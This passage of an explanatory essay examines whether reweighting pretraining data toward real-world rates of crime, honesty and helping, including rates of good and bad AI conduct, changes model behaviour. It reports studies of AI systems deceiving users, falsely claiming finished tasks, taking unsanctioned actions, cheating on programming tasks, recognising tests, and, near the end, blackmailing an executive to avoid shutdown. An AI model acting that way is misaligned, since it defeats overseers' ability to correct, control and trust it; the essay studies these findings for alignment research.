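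None of these objectives measures how often people harm or help each other in the text. If the proxy model were furthest behind on news, DoReMi would add news. If that brought news to 70% of the invented corpus, harm would rise to 29.5%, and the developer would see only that the loss had improved. A high loss is also a poor guide to what a model needs, because it can reflect new information, noise, an inherently difficult subject or very short texts, as *DomainPilot* points out.

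Quality filters also change the shares of different genres. According to Xie and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM selected web pages that resembled formal text from Wikipedia and books. Such a filter probably removes a lot of informal talk, the source the invented example needs more of.

With three or more sources, a developer could use the same search methods to find the best-performing mix among those that give the intended rate of harm.

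Clustering could make this more precise. Suppose that a third of the news encounters come from crime reports, where 90% involve harm, and that the rate in all other news is 15%, for the original 40% overall. Starting from the even mix, deleting only the crime reports lowers harm in the corpus to 9%, almost as low as in the 10:90 mix, and keeps two thirds of the news. As the developer divides sources more finely, the scheme turns into a frequency-based one and needs equally accurate labels.

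### What shrinks and what could take its place

Moving from the even mix to the 10:90 mix cuts news to a fifth of its former share. The training data then contains fewer reports of assaults, but also fewer reports of elections, scientific discoveries and court rulings. It may also contain fewer published crime statistics, from which models appear to learn some rates directly. Reducing news could therefore make a model's estimates of crime less accurate, even if its stories become more peaceful.

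History and court records would also get less weight, because so much of them concerns war, persecution and crime. A model trained on less history would have less evidence of how persecution begins and who resists it. Court records show what happened to the offender and what evidence convinced the judge, which short news reports often leave out. A model trained on fewer court records might underestimate how often wrongdoing has consequences.

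The compilers of the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words from the 1990s, faced a similar choice with speech. They recruited 124 adults, selected to balance sex, age and social class, who recorded their conversations for up to a week. Váradi recounts that they limited this method because it would have missed lectures, broadcast interviews and legal proceedings, in which few people speak and many listen. They instead collected more than half of the spoken material by type of situation.

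Such recordings are a good source of ordinary conduct because they capture acts like thanking a waiter or offering a lift without anyone having to decide that the act is worth writing about. Time-use surveys have a similar advantage because they ask people to account for a whole day, including the hours when nothing notable happened. But an entry such as "shopping" doesn't show whether the shopper returned extra change given by mistake. Diaries contain more about motives and small kindnesses, although the diarist still chooses what to record.

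The supply of this material is tiny compared with what training requires. The recorded conversations in the British National Corpus come to about four million words. To make them 1% of a pretraining run of 500 billion tokens, a developer would have to repeat them roughly a thousand times, far more than experiments have found useful. Collecting and transcribing more is slow, as Raineri and Debras note. They describe linguists using plays as the closest available substitute for speech, in one case to study how people talked in nineteenth-century France. That may work for grammar, but plays depend on conflict, so they would be a poor substitute for ordinary behaviour.

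For AI systems, the nearest equivalent to recorded conversation is the log of a real session. Logs include successes, such as a correctly reformatted spreadsheet, as well as failures, such as an invented citation. Companies with popular assistants have far more logs than linguists have recordings of speech. But users' privacy limits what developers can do with the logs, and they go out of date with each new release.

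## Which population statistics would the weights need, and how reliable are they?

The numerator of every importance weight is how often a behaviour occurs in the world. Plečko and colleagues found that existing models are poor sources of population statistics, so a developer can't get this frequency by asking one. Governments publish useful figures for the more serious crimes, and researchers have measured a few kinds of honesty and helping. Even these figures can differ several-fold depending on the unit, the questionnaire or the country.

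### Per life, per year or per day

Shwartz and Choi's figure for murder, 1 in 229, is the risk over an American lifetime. An annual rate of 5 per 100,000 describes much the same danger but is 87 times smaller. The matching daily rate, about 1 in 7.3 million, is 32,000 times smaller than the lifetime risk.

The right statistic for the weight depends on how much time a passage covers. Suppose one in ten of the life stories in a corpus ends in murder. Using the lifetime risk, the stories that end in murder get a weight of 0.044. If the passages are instead accounts of a single day, and one in ten contains a murder, the weight is 0.0000014. A developer who used the lifetime risk for the single-day accounts would leave murder 32,000 times too common. The choice is hard for most text, since a novel, for example, may cover forty years or one afternoon.

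The weights also depend on what the statistic counts. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, distinguish three measures from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which asks people about crimes against them. *Victimizations* count each time someone was a victim, *incidents* count criminal acts (one act can have several victims), and *prevalence* is the share of people who were victims at least once. In 2024 there were 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, but only 14.5 people in every 1,000 were victims, because some suffered more than one crime. For property crime there were 97.6 victimizations per 1,000 households, while 73.4 households in every 1,000 had at least one, according to the Bureau's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*.

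None of these figures measures how many people commit crimes, which a developer needs to know for a story told from the offender's side. Police records come closer. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) lists 149,332 robberies from the agencies that file detailed reports, with 190,927 victims and 208,783 known offenders. But someone who commits five robberies presumably appears five times, so the total doesn't give the share of people who rob. Police also fail to identify many offenders. In 2025 they cleared 47% of the violent crimes in their records and 17% of the property crimes, mostly by arresting someone, so statistics about the kind of person who steals describe the thieves who were caught.

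### Police records and victim surveys

The FBI estimates that there were 327.6 violent crimes per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), which reports the latest victim survey, gives 25.7 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. That is 2,570 per 100,000, nearly eight times the FBI's rate.

Most of that gap comes from a difference in definition. The survey counts simple assault, meaning an attack or threat without a weapon or serious injury, and the FBI's total leaves it out. Without simple assault, the survey finds 2.16 million serious violent victimizations, about twice the FBI's 1.12 million offences. The survey's property crime rate is seven times the FBI's, partly because the survey divides by households and the FBI by inhabitants. The survey's property crime total is 2.8 times the FBI's (14.9 million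 against 5.2 million). Even this ratio understates the gap, because the FBI's total includes thefts from shops and other businesses, while the survey covers only households.

The choice of source would feed straight into the weights. At 4.1 per 100,000, the United States had about 14,000 murders in 2025. The survey can't count murders, since it relies on interviewing victims, so a developer has to combine the two sources:

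| Murder as a share of | Source for the other crimes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violent crime | Police records | 1.25% |
| Serious violent crime | Victim survey | 0.64% |
| All violent crime, with simple assault | Victim survey | 0.19% |

The first row would give a murder story nearly seven times the weight that the last row would, even though all the numbers come from the same government department and year.

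Much of the difference between the sources comes from crimes that victims never report. Some victims fear reprisals or don't want to get the offender into trouble, and others consider the matter too trivial or expect the police to do nothing. Tapp and Coen estimate that 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations were reported to the police in 2024. The share ranges from 75% for car theft to 25% for most other theft, so a developer who relied on police records would overstate car theft about threefold relative to most other theft.

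Correcting police figures with these shares is risky for rarer crimes. The share of rapes and sexual assaults that reached the police fell from 46% in the 2023 survey to 24% in the 2024 one. Dividing the police count by the 2023 share roughly doubles it, while dividing by the 2024 share roughly quadruples it. For robbery, the share rose from 42% to 73%. Victims' reporting habits can hardly have changed that much in a year. The more likely reason is that few people in any sample have been robbed or raped, and the 2024 figures use only half the usual sample.

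Even crimes that victims report don't all show up in police statistics. The survey implies that victims or witnesses reported about 1.5 million serious violent crimes to the police in 2024, but the FBI's estimate for that year comes to about 1.2 million. Police may have classified some of the events as less serious or not recorded them. The survey also counts victims, whereas the FBI sometimes counts incidents, and it covers a slightly different period.

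### What a new questionnaire did to the crime rate

The victim survey is the better source for most crimes, but its results depend on how interviewers ask. In 2024, the Bureau of Justice Statistics randomly divided its sample and gave half of the households the old questionnaire and half a new one. The new version uses shorter, more specific questions to help people remember incidents, according to The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* (2026). The two halves gave these rates, per 1,000 people for the violent crimes and per 1,000 households for the thefts:

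| Crime, 2024 | Old questions | New questions | Share that reached the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | 24% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | 40% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | 69% |
| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 73% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | 75% |
| Other theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | 25% |

The crime analyst Asher (2026) observes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the difference was generally greater for crimes that often go unreported. That fits the violent crimes well. Car theft is an exception, since victims report most car thefts but the new questions still yielded 41% more of them.

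The rate for all violent crime rose from 23.3 to 28.7. The new figure has a standard error of 1.9 and the old one is uncertain too, so chance could account for a good part of the rise. The rise in property crime, from 97.6 to 138.0, is too large to be due to chance. But about a quarter of it comes from vandalism, which only the new total includes. Without vandalism, the new figure is 127.6.

The change also makes the trend easy to misread. Anyone comparing the old rate for 2024 with the new rate for 2025 would conclude that violence had risen from 23.3 to 25.7. With the same questions in both years, it fell from 28.7 to 25.7. There was a similar effect in 2013, when the FBI began collecting data under a revised definition of rape and the recorded rate rose by 36% in a year.

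Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, reports that only about 49% of the 2024 sample answered the survey, and warns that the published confidence intervals ignore measurement error and any bias from the missing responses. In 2025, 53% of households took part and 78% of the eligible people in them gave an interview, so roughly four in ten eligible people were interviewed. A lapse in government funding also stopped interviews in October and November. To compensate, statisticians multiplied the weights for the other four months of that half-year by 1.5, according to Truman and Tapp. This is importance weighting, and it is right only if the missing months resembled the other four.

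The American headline rates also leave out fraud, which is very common. In England and Wales, where the victim survey includes fraud, the Office for National Statistics estimated about 9.4 million crimes in the year to March 2025, of which about 4.2 million were frauds. A corpus weighted to the American rates would have no target for how often dishonesty by phone or online should appear.

Surveys of victims can't measure crimes without a direct victim, such as drug use. The police see only a small part of it too. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, one of the ten American datasets that Plečko and colleagues used, instead asks people about their own drug use. Self-reports can cover acts that no one else knows about, but people have a reason to understate what they did, especially if it was serious.

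### What the wallet experiment measured

Experimenters who study honesty create the opportunities for dishonesty themselves, so they can count how often people don't take them. Crime statistics lack that count. Cohn and colleagues handed over about 400 wallets in a typical country, enough to estimate a national rate to within about five percentage points. Sampling error therefore can't explain why national rates ranged from 14% to 76%.

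They also collected a subset of the reported wallets to check whether the people who sent emails had taken any money, and more than 98% of it was still there. Security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference to the reporting rate, so fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with money alone, presumably because the key mattered to the owner.

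The main dispute is about China, one of the countries where only 8 to 20% of wallets came back, according to the University of Zurich. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment of Cohn and colleagues there, but also checked whether they could recover the wallet from where they had left it. About as many employees sent an email as in the original experiment, but many others had put the wallet somewhere safe, so the recovery rate was much higher than the original result had suggested.

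Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, three of the original experimenters, replied that emailing is the better sign of honesty. In the Chinese data, money was missing from 5% of the recovered wallets when the recipient had emailed and from 13% when the recipient had not, although that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). They also point out that 88% of the wallets came back when the recipient emailed, compared with 64% when the recipient didn't. The argument grew heated. The title of a 2024 blog post about it, *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS*, comes from an email by the economist Ray Fisman.

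The reply supports the claim that people who emailed were more honest on average. For a base rate, though, the 64% recovery rate among people who didn't email matters more. If 20% of employees email, the email count gives a return rate of 20%, while counting recovered wallets gives 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 64%, or 69%. A developer who used the email count would greatly overestimate how often Chinese employees keep a stranger's wallet. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* suggests one reason for the low email count. Chinese participants said they were much more likely to put their WeChat contact than an email address on things they might lose.

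Another objection, from the ethics teaching site Ethics Unwrapped, is that the research assistant who handed over the wallet may have set an example for the employee by visibly deciding not to keep it. If so, the experiment overstates how often people return a wallet they find when alone. The high return rate for wallets dropped in the open in Toronto is evidence against this, but data from one city isn't conclusive.

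The Wellbeing Research Centre (2025) reports that, worldwide, wallets are returned about twice as often as people expect. The expectations come from a 2019 poll which, as Helliwell and colleagues explain, asked about a wallet found by a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer, whereas the experiments mostly involved employees behind a counter. Because the expected and actual rates come from different situations, the factor of two would make a poor correction factor. Experts also misjudge such rates. Cohn and colleagues asked 279 leading economists to predict the American results. The economists expected 69% of empty wallets and 66% of the fullest ones to be returned, but the actual return rate rose with the amount of money.

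### Fights, lies and small favours

Surveillance cameras record how people behave without anyone having to report it. In *Would I be helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. In nine out of ten conflicts, at least one bystander did something to help, such as calming an aggressor, pulling people apart or comforting the victim. The rate was similar in all three countries, although South Africans feel much less safe in public.

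That is a rate per conflict, and the rate per bystander can be far lower. Suppose ten people are watching and each independently has a 21% chance of stepping in. The chance that at least one steps in is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 90%. So the result is compatible with the older laboratory finding that an individual is less likely to help when others are present. A story about a fight in a crowded street should usually include somebody who intervenes. If the story follows one particular onlooker, he should usually stand and watch. However, the footage comes from city-centre cameras, so it provides no evidence about violence at home.

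In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) studied conduct away from cameras by contacting 1,252 American and Canadian adults on their phones several times a day. They asked whether each person had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and about 29% of the replies reported one. People reported doing good things more often than bad, but the acts they had only heard about were more often bad, so reporting bias is already present in conversation, before anyone writes anything down.

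The 29% is hard to use as a world frequency because it combines four kinds of contact with an act, and each participant decided what counted as moral. Someone who holds a door open every morning probably doesn't think of it as a moral act when prompted by phone, so the method, like text, misses such routine good conduct. People may also forget or excuse their own bad behaviour.

The statistics on lying are better because participants can count their lies. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% said they had told none, and 5% told almost half of the lies. A single day can't show whether those people were habitual liars or just having a bad day, so Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan followed 632 people for 91 days in *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence* (2021).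 They collected 116,366 lies, about two per person per day. Around three quarters of participants lied little throughout. Stable differences between people explained 58% of the variation, and day-to-day changes explained the rest.

These studies support several different base rates for lying. In the 2010 survey, 40% of people lied on a given day. In the later diaries, lies made up 7% of all communication, and nearly nine in ten of them were white lies. A developer who weighted individual conversations by the 40% figure would make lying almost six times too common. To match serious deception, the developer would need a rate of less than 1% of communication. All of these figures are self-reported, and the most dishonest participants have the least reason to report their lies accurately.

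The closest thing to a count of routine decency comes from video recordings of people at home and at work. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) analysed requests for small, immediate help, such as passing a utensil, in eight cultures on five continents. Somebody made such a request about every two minutes and 17 seconds. People granted them about seven times as often as they refused them, and about six times as often as they ignored them. They usually gave a reason for refusing but none for helping.

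This is a good base rate for a large class of behaviour that almost nobody writes about, but it covers only small favours between people who already know each other. People may also have behaved a little better because they were being filmed, though that is hard to keep up when a request comes every two minutes.

### What varies and what nobody counts

Murder has the best records of any crime, but its rate still differs widely between places. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) gives a worldwide rate of 5.8 per 100,000 people for 2021, with 15.0 in the Americas and 2.2 in Europe. Weights based on the worldwide rate would make murder almost three times as common in stories set in Europe as it is in real life there. English web text comes from many countries, and it is often unclear which country a passage comes from.

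Rates also change within a few years. The FBI's murder rate fell from 6.6 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 4.1 in 2025, and its robbery rate in 2025 was a third of the 2006 rate. Helliwell and colleagues report that helping strangers was also 18% more common worldwide in 2024 than in 2017–19. A corpus contains text from all these years and from earlier centuries. The developer would want current rates for a model that answers questions about the present, but would need rates from the 1970s to keep a novel about that decade accurate.

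Within one country and year, rates vary widely with the situation. In the old-format survey for 2024, people aged 18 to 24 suffered 34.8 violent victimizations per 1,000, and those aged 65 or older suffered 7.5. The rate was 12.5 for married people and 74.7 for separated people. Each of these subgroup figures is less certain than the national one, so narrowing the situation, as the weighting formula requires, makes the numerator less reliable.

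Some kinds of behaviour, such as private cruelty, have no usable statistic. Much private cruelty, such as a parent's contempt for a child or years of humiliation in a marriage, isn't a crime, so crime statistics omit it. When it is a crime, the victim may be under 12 and excluded from the crime survey, or may be unwilling to report it with the offender in the next room.

Harms that people avoid doing are even harder to count, because nobody knows how often people had the chance to do them. Crime rates are usually given per person, not per opportunity. If the average American has ten encounters a day with other people, a rate of 25.7 violent victimizations per 1,000 people in a year means that about one encounter in 142,000 ends in violence. With three encounters a day, it is one in 43,000. Scenes in text are mostly encounters, so a developer would need the rate per encounter, which depends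 on a guess about how many encounters people have.

Routine decency is the largest of these categories, but researchers have measured very little of it apart from responses to small requests. There is no figure for how often people give back extra change or let a provocation pass. A scheme that reweights only the behaviours with good statistics would correct the frequency of murder and theft but leave most kindness at its existing frequency in the corpus.

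### How often AI systems misbehave

Public databases of AI incidents are the most visible source of data on how AI systems behave. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically, so both have the reporting bias that the weights are supposed to remove. They also do not measure how much people use the systems, which is needed to calculate a rate. If a database adds 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. An incident may also involve a person misusing a system that followed instructions, which is a different behaviour from a system deceiving its user.

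Tests record the total number of runs, so a failure rate can be calculated, but designers choose the situations to provoke failure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions (steps nobody had authorised) in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). With so few runs, the underlying rate in the same test could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

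Sampling error is a smaller problem than not knowing how often real tasks resemble the test, which is needed to turn 8.2% into a world frequency. Assuming systems took unsanctioned actions only in tasks like those in the test, the rate in ordinary use would be about one in 12,000 if such tasks were one in 1,000 of real tasks, and about one in 120 if they were one in ten. The test result is equally compatible with both rates. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which could make the measured rate too high or too low.

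Developers' monitoring is the best potential source because developers can see ordinary use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reports that, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, deception occurred in 4.8% of responses from the earlier model o3 and in 2.1% of GPT-5's responses when it reasoned before answering. Deception here includes claiming to have finished an unfinished task. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

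*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. This figure measures the potential for harm in an exchange between user and model, so it is not a rate of misconduct by the model. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms by the classifier could account for much of the total.

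The OpenAI and Anthropic figures differ by a factor of more than 20, but one is a rate per response and the other a rate per conversation. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't check the figures without access to private conversations. Neither figure covers agents that work for hours with access to files and the internet, where an unsanctioned action would do the most damage. There appears to be no published rate for such agents in ordinary use.

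### The best available figures

The table gives the strongest source for each behaviour. The American crime figures are for 2025.

| Behaviour | Best source | Unit | Figure | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | FBI | Per 100,000 inhabitants per year | 4.1 | Differs greatly between countries and years |
| Rape, robbery and aggravated assault | Truman and Tapp | Victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older per year | 7.4 | About six in ten people in the sample gave no interview |
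| Property crime | Truman and Tapp | Victimizations per 1,000 households per year | 111.2 | Leaves out businesses and depends on the questionnaire |
| Reporting a lost wallet to its owner | Cohn and colleagues | Per wallet handed to an employee | 40% without money, 51% with | Email misses wallets that staff kept safe |
| Helping in a public conflict | Philpot and colleagues | Per conflict on camera | About 90% | Says little about each bystander or about private places |
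| Lying | Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan | Lies per person per day | About 2 | Liars report on themselves, and a few people tell most of the lies |
| Granting a small request | Rossi and colleagues | Per request between people who know each other | About 7 granted for each refusal | Excludes strangers and costly favours |
| Deceptive response by an AI system | OpenAI | Per GPT-5 reasoning response in ChatGPT | 2.1% | The company's own measurement of a model it has replaced |
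| Unsanctioned action by an AI system | UK AI Security Institute | Per test run | 10 in 122 | The share of real tasks that resemble the test is unknown |

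## Does changing the frequencies in training data change what a model does?

Changing the frequencies often changes the model, but rarely by as much as one would expect from the weights. Weights on individual examples can lose their effect when a network sees the same examples many times. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems greatly changed how small language models answered questions about such systems. Results are mixed in larger models, and later training weakened or erased the effect in several experiments.

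### Weights that fade with long training

The best-known evidence against importance weights comes from Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weights made no visible difference. On a typical test picture, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the answer, about the same as the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

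The effect fades because the network can learn to classify every training picture correctly. After that, it can reduce its loss only by becoming more confident. Let *m* be the margin by which the network favours the right answer. Once *m* is large, the loss on a picture is close to e^(−*m*), so a picture with weight *w* contributes about

*w* × e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − log *w*)).

A weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting log 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. That is a big change when the margin is 6 and a small one when it is 100. Theoretical work on simple networks inspired the experiments. It shows that margins keep growing as long as training continues.

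A penalty on large parameters, called L2 regularisation, stops the margins from growing and restored part of the weights' effect. But that effect then depends on the size of the penalty, which Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose. Removing pictures worked better. When they discarded some of the cats or some of the dogs, the network's answers shifted towards the other animal, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. This favours reweighting the data by discarding examples of over-reported behaviour. The effect of repeating examples of under-reported behaviour should fade just as the effect of weighting them does, since in the theory the final solution depends on which examples exist, not how often each appears.

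Later work has mostly supported the finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained mathematically why the effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), that analysis also implies that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect how well a model does on new data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and again found that the effect faded, and that L2 regularisation helped only when the training data had equal numbers of examples in each class.

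### Why one pass through the text is different

Unlike telling cats from dogs, language modelling involves openings that can have several endings, as in the lost-wallet passages. No model can be confident and right every time, so the best prediction gives each ending an intermediate probability, which reweighting the training data can change.

However, ambiguity alone does not guarantee this. Byrd and Lipton also gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, so that no sensible rule could fit them all. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the mislabelled pictures. A language model could likewise memorise how a passage ends if it trained on the passage often enough to identify it from some detail, such as the clerk's name.

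The number of passes over the data therefore matters. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers normally train BERT on such tasks for three or four. Pretraining that uses most documents once should stop long before the effect of the weights fades. The effect is more likely to fade for passages that a scheme repeats 14 times, especially in large models, which memorise more easily. This is inferred from small classifiers, though, and testing it directly would require training a language model on weighted text in a single pass.

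### Balanced words, biased models

Even when reweighting does affect a model, the model may still learn the old pattern from elsewhere in the data. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, using tasks where a single word should not reveal the answer. In one task, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the training examples containing the word "nobody", 2,368 were contradictions and only 13 were not. A model can therefore score well by answering "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears.

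Serrano and colleagues searched for weights that would spread every common word evenly across the answers. A frequency-based scheme is similar, but its target is a real-world rate instead of an even split. They adjusted for thousands of words at once and made three of four datasets more balanced. They then trained new models with those weights in the loss.

The measure of bias was the difference between a model's accuracy on examples where a word came with its usual answer and its accuracy on examples where it did not. An unbiased model should do equally well on both. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased than those trained on the original data, but strong evidence of bias remained, even in models that could not have learned it from pretraining because they had none.

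Serrano and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the rare examples lack variety. If "nobody" were the only word to correct, each of the 13 exceptions would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and 13 sentences are too few to teach a general rule. The other is that balancing single words made pairs of adjacent words less balanced, so the models could still learn the old pattern from the pairs. They doubt that anyone can remove bias from words and longer phrases at the same time.

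A developer who reweights data about behaviour could likewise get the overall share of honest clerks right while strengthening a false link between dishonesty and, say, night clerks at cheap hotels. The experiment does not show how often this would happen in pretraining, since these models learned a narrow task from labelled examples. The main models were also trained for 15 passes through the data, so some of the remaining bias could come from the fading that Byrd and Lipton described.

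### Adding good and bad examples of AI conduct

Tice and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the content of pretraining text affects conduct. They compared four of the fairly small language models they had built:

- The baseline model learned from ordinary, unfiltered text.
- For the filtered model, they removed the text that their lists of blocked terms had flagged as being about AI, and filled the gap by repeating other documents.
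- For the third model, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, equal to about 1% of the training tokens.
- For the fourth, they added the same amount of text about AI systems that behave well.

Language models wrote the synthetic documents in the style of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each document describes an AI system in a situation like one of 2,671 test questions and explains why the system rejects the alternative. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the system's own values. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook on AI safety, had no matching documents.

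The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect also appeared on questions that no document had been written to match. Bad examples made the model only slightly worse, and only on questions with matching documents.

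The total amount of text about AI can hardly explain the drop from 45% to 9%, because the original data already had about nine times as much flagged text as the synthetic documents added. That flagged text covers everything from product news to films, while the synthetic documents supply about two million tokens for each matched question. The synthetic documents probably changed the frequencies a great deal within the situations the questions describe, even though they hardly changed the corpus as a whole. This supports calculating weights within each situation.

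The filtered model's result is harder to interpret. The filter removed favourable and neutral text about AI along with the hostile portrayals, so the fall to 31% shows that the text as a whole made the answers worse, but not which part was responsible. The question format may also have contributed to the fall. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. Of all their models, the baseline had the strongest preference for one answer position, which could have pulled its score towards 50%.

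### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action on the matched questions 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, the model given bad examples 21% and the model given good ones 9%. On the questions without matching documents, the rates were 31%, 23%, 15% and 7%, in the same order.

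The model trained on bad examples had gone from worst to second best. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily steer a model away from bad behaviour if the model has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. They did not test this explanation, and the same model had already become better aligned early in midtraining, which was odd because it was still being trained on bad examples.

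The reversal did not occur when the bad examples came late. Tice and colleagues trained more models that had synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra final stage of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These models saw about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth or less of what the first models saw. On the matched questions, they chose the misaligned action at these rates:

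| Synthetic documents | When added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 34% |
| Good | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good | Final stage only | 1% | 9% |
| Bad | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad | Final stage only | 74% | 43% |

In the base models, documents added late in training had a larger effect than ten times as many spread over the whole of training. The importance-weight formula has no term for document order, so it can't account for this. Late insertion is convenient for developers because they can try several mixes on one pretrained model. However, a corpus with the right overall frequencies could produce the wrong behaviour if its last part were unrepresentative.

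Adding the good examples modestly lowered average scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, from 49% to 45% when they were added throughout training and to 47% when they were added late. The score on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, fell from 66% to 55%, while the score for following instructions did not change. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

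### What two-choice questions leave out

In all these tests, the model only picks one of two written answers. It does not have to notice a chance to misbehave, plan how to do so, or keep to its choice over a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the questions measure inclination rather than execution, and that models of this size could not manage realistic tests with tools.

The questions also resemble the training documents. Even those without matching documents came from writing on AI safety and asked about similar dangers in the same format. Tice and colleagues found signs that this similarity matters. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI character, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, but adding these stories in midtraining worked much less well than adding the synthetic documents. Most of a novel's text describes plot and scenery, and a small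 model may not be able to apply an AI companion's kindness on a river journey to a question about shutdown.

Personality questionnaires likewise showed a fairly narrow effect. The base model given good examples scored lower than the baseline on psychopathy and on willingness to manipulate others, but broader traits such as agreeableness hardly changed. After post-training, most of the personality differences were gone.

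### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 good documents, another on 230,000 bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning (rewarding a model's successful attempts at tasks) on mathematics and programming. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

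On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller and all three did much better than the small models. The order did not hold in less similar tests. In conversation tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same on all but two measures. The first blackmailed less, but the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible programming tasks that encourage cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

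Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well in every conversation test as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents helped by making alignment more prominent, whether the AI systems in them behaved well or badly. If so, the ratio of good conduct to bad would matter less than how often alignment comes up, and a reweighting scheme that changed only the ratio would have little effect on such tests.

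This result is weaker evidence against reweighting than it appears. The documents totalled about 340 million tokens, which OpenAI acknowledges may be too few, and the model was trained on them separately from other data, at a single point in training. OpenAI also says such documents may make a model better at recognising tests, in which case its scores could improve without its behaviour improving.

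### Did stories about evil AI cause blackmail?

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models behave when threatened with replacement. In the best-known scenario, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies did so at similar or somewhat lower rates. The 96% is a model frequency for a fictional scenario designed to provoke blackmail, and Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

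Anthropic now believes that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*, 2026). In the company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues are more careful, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

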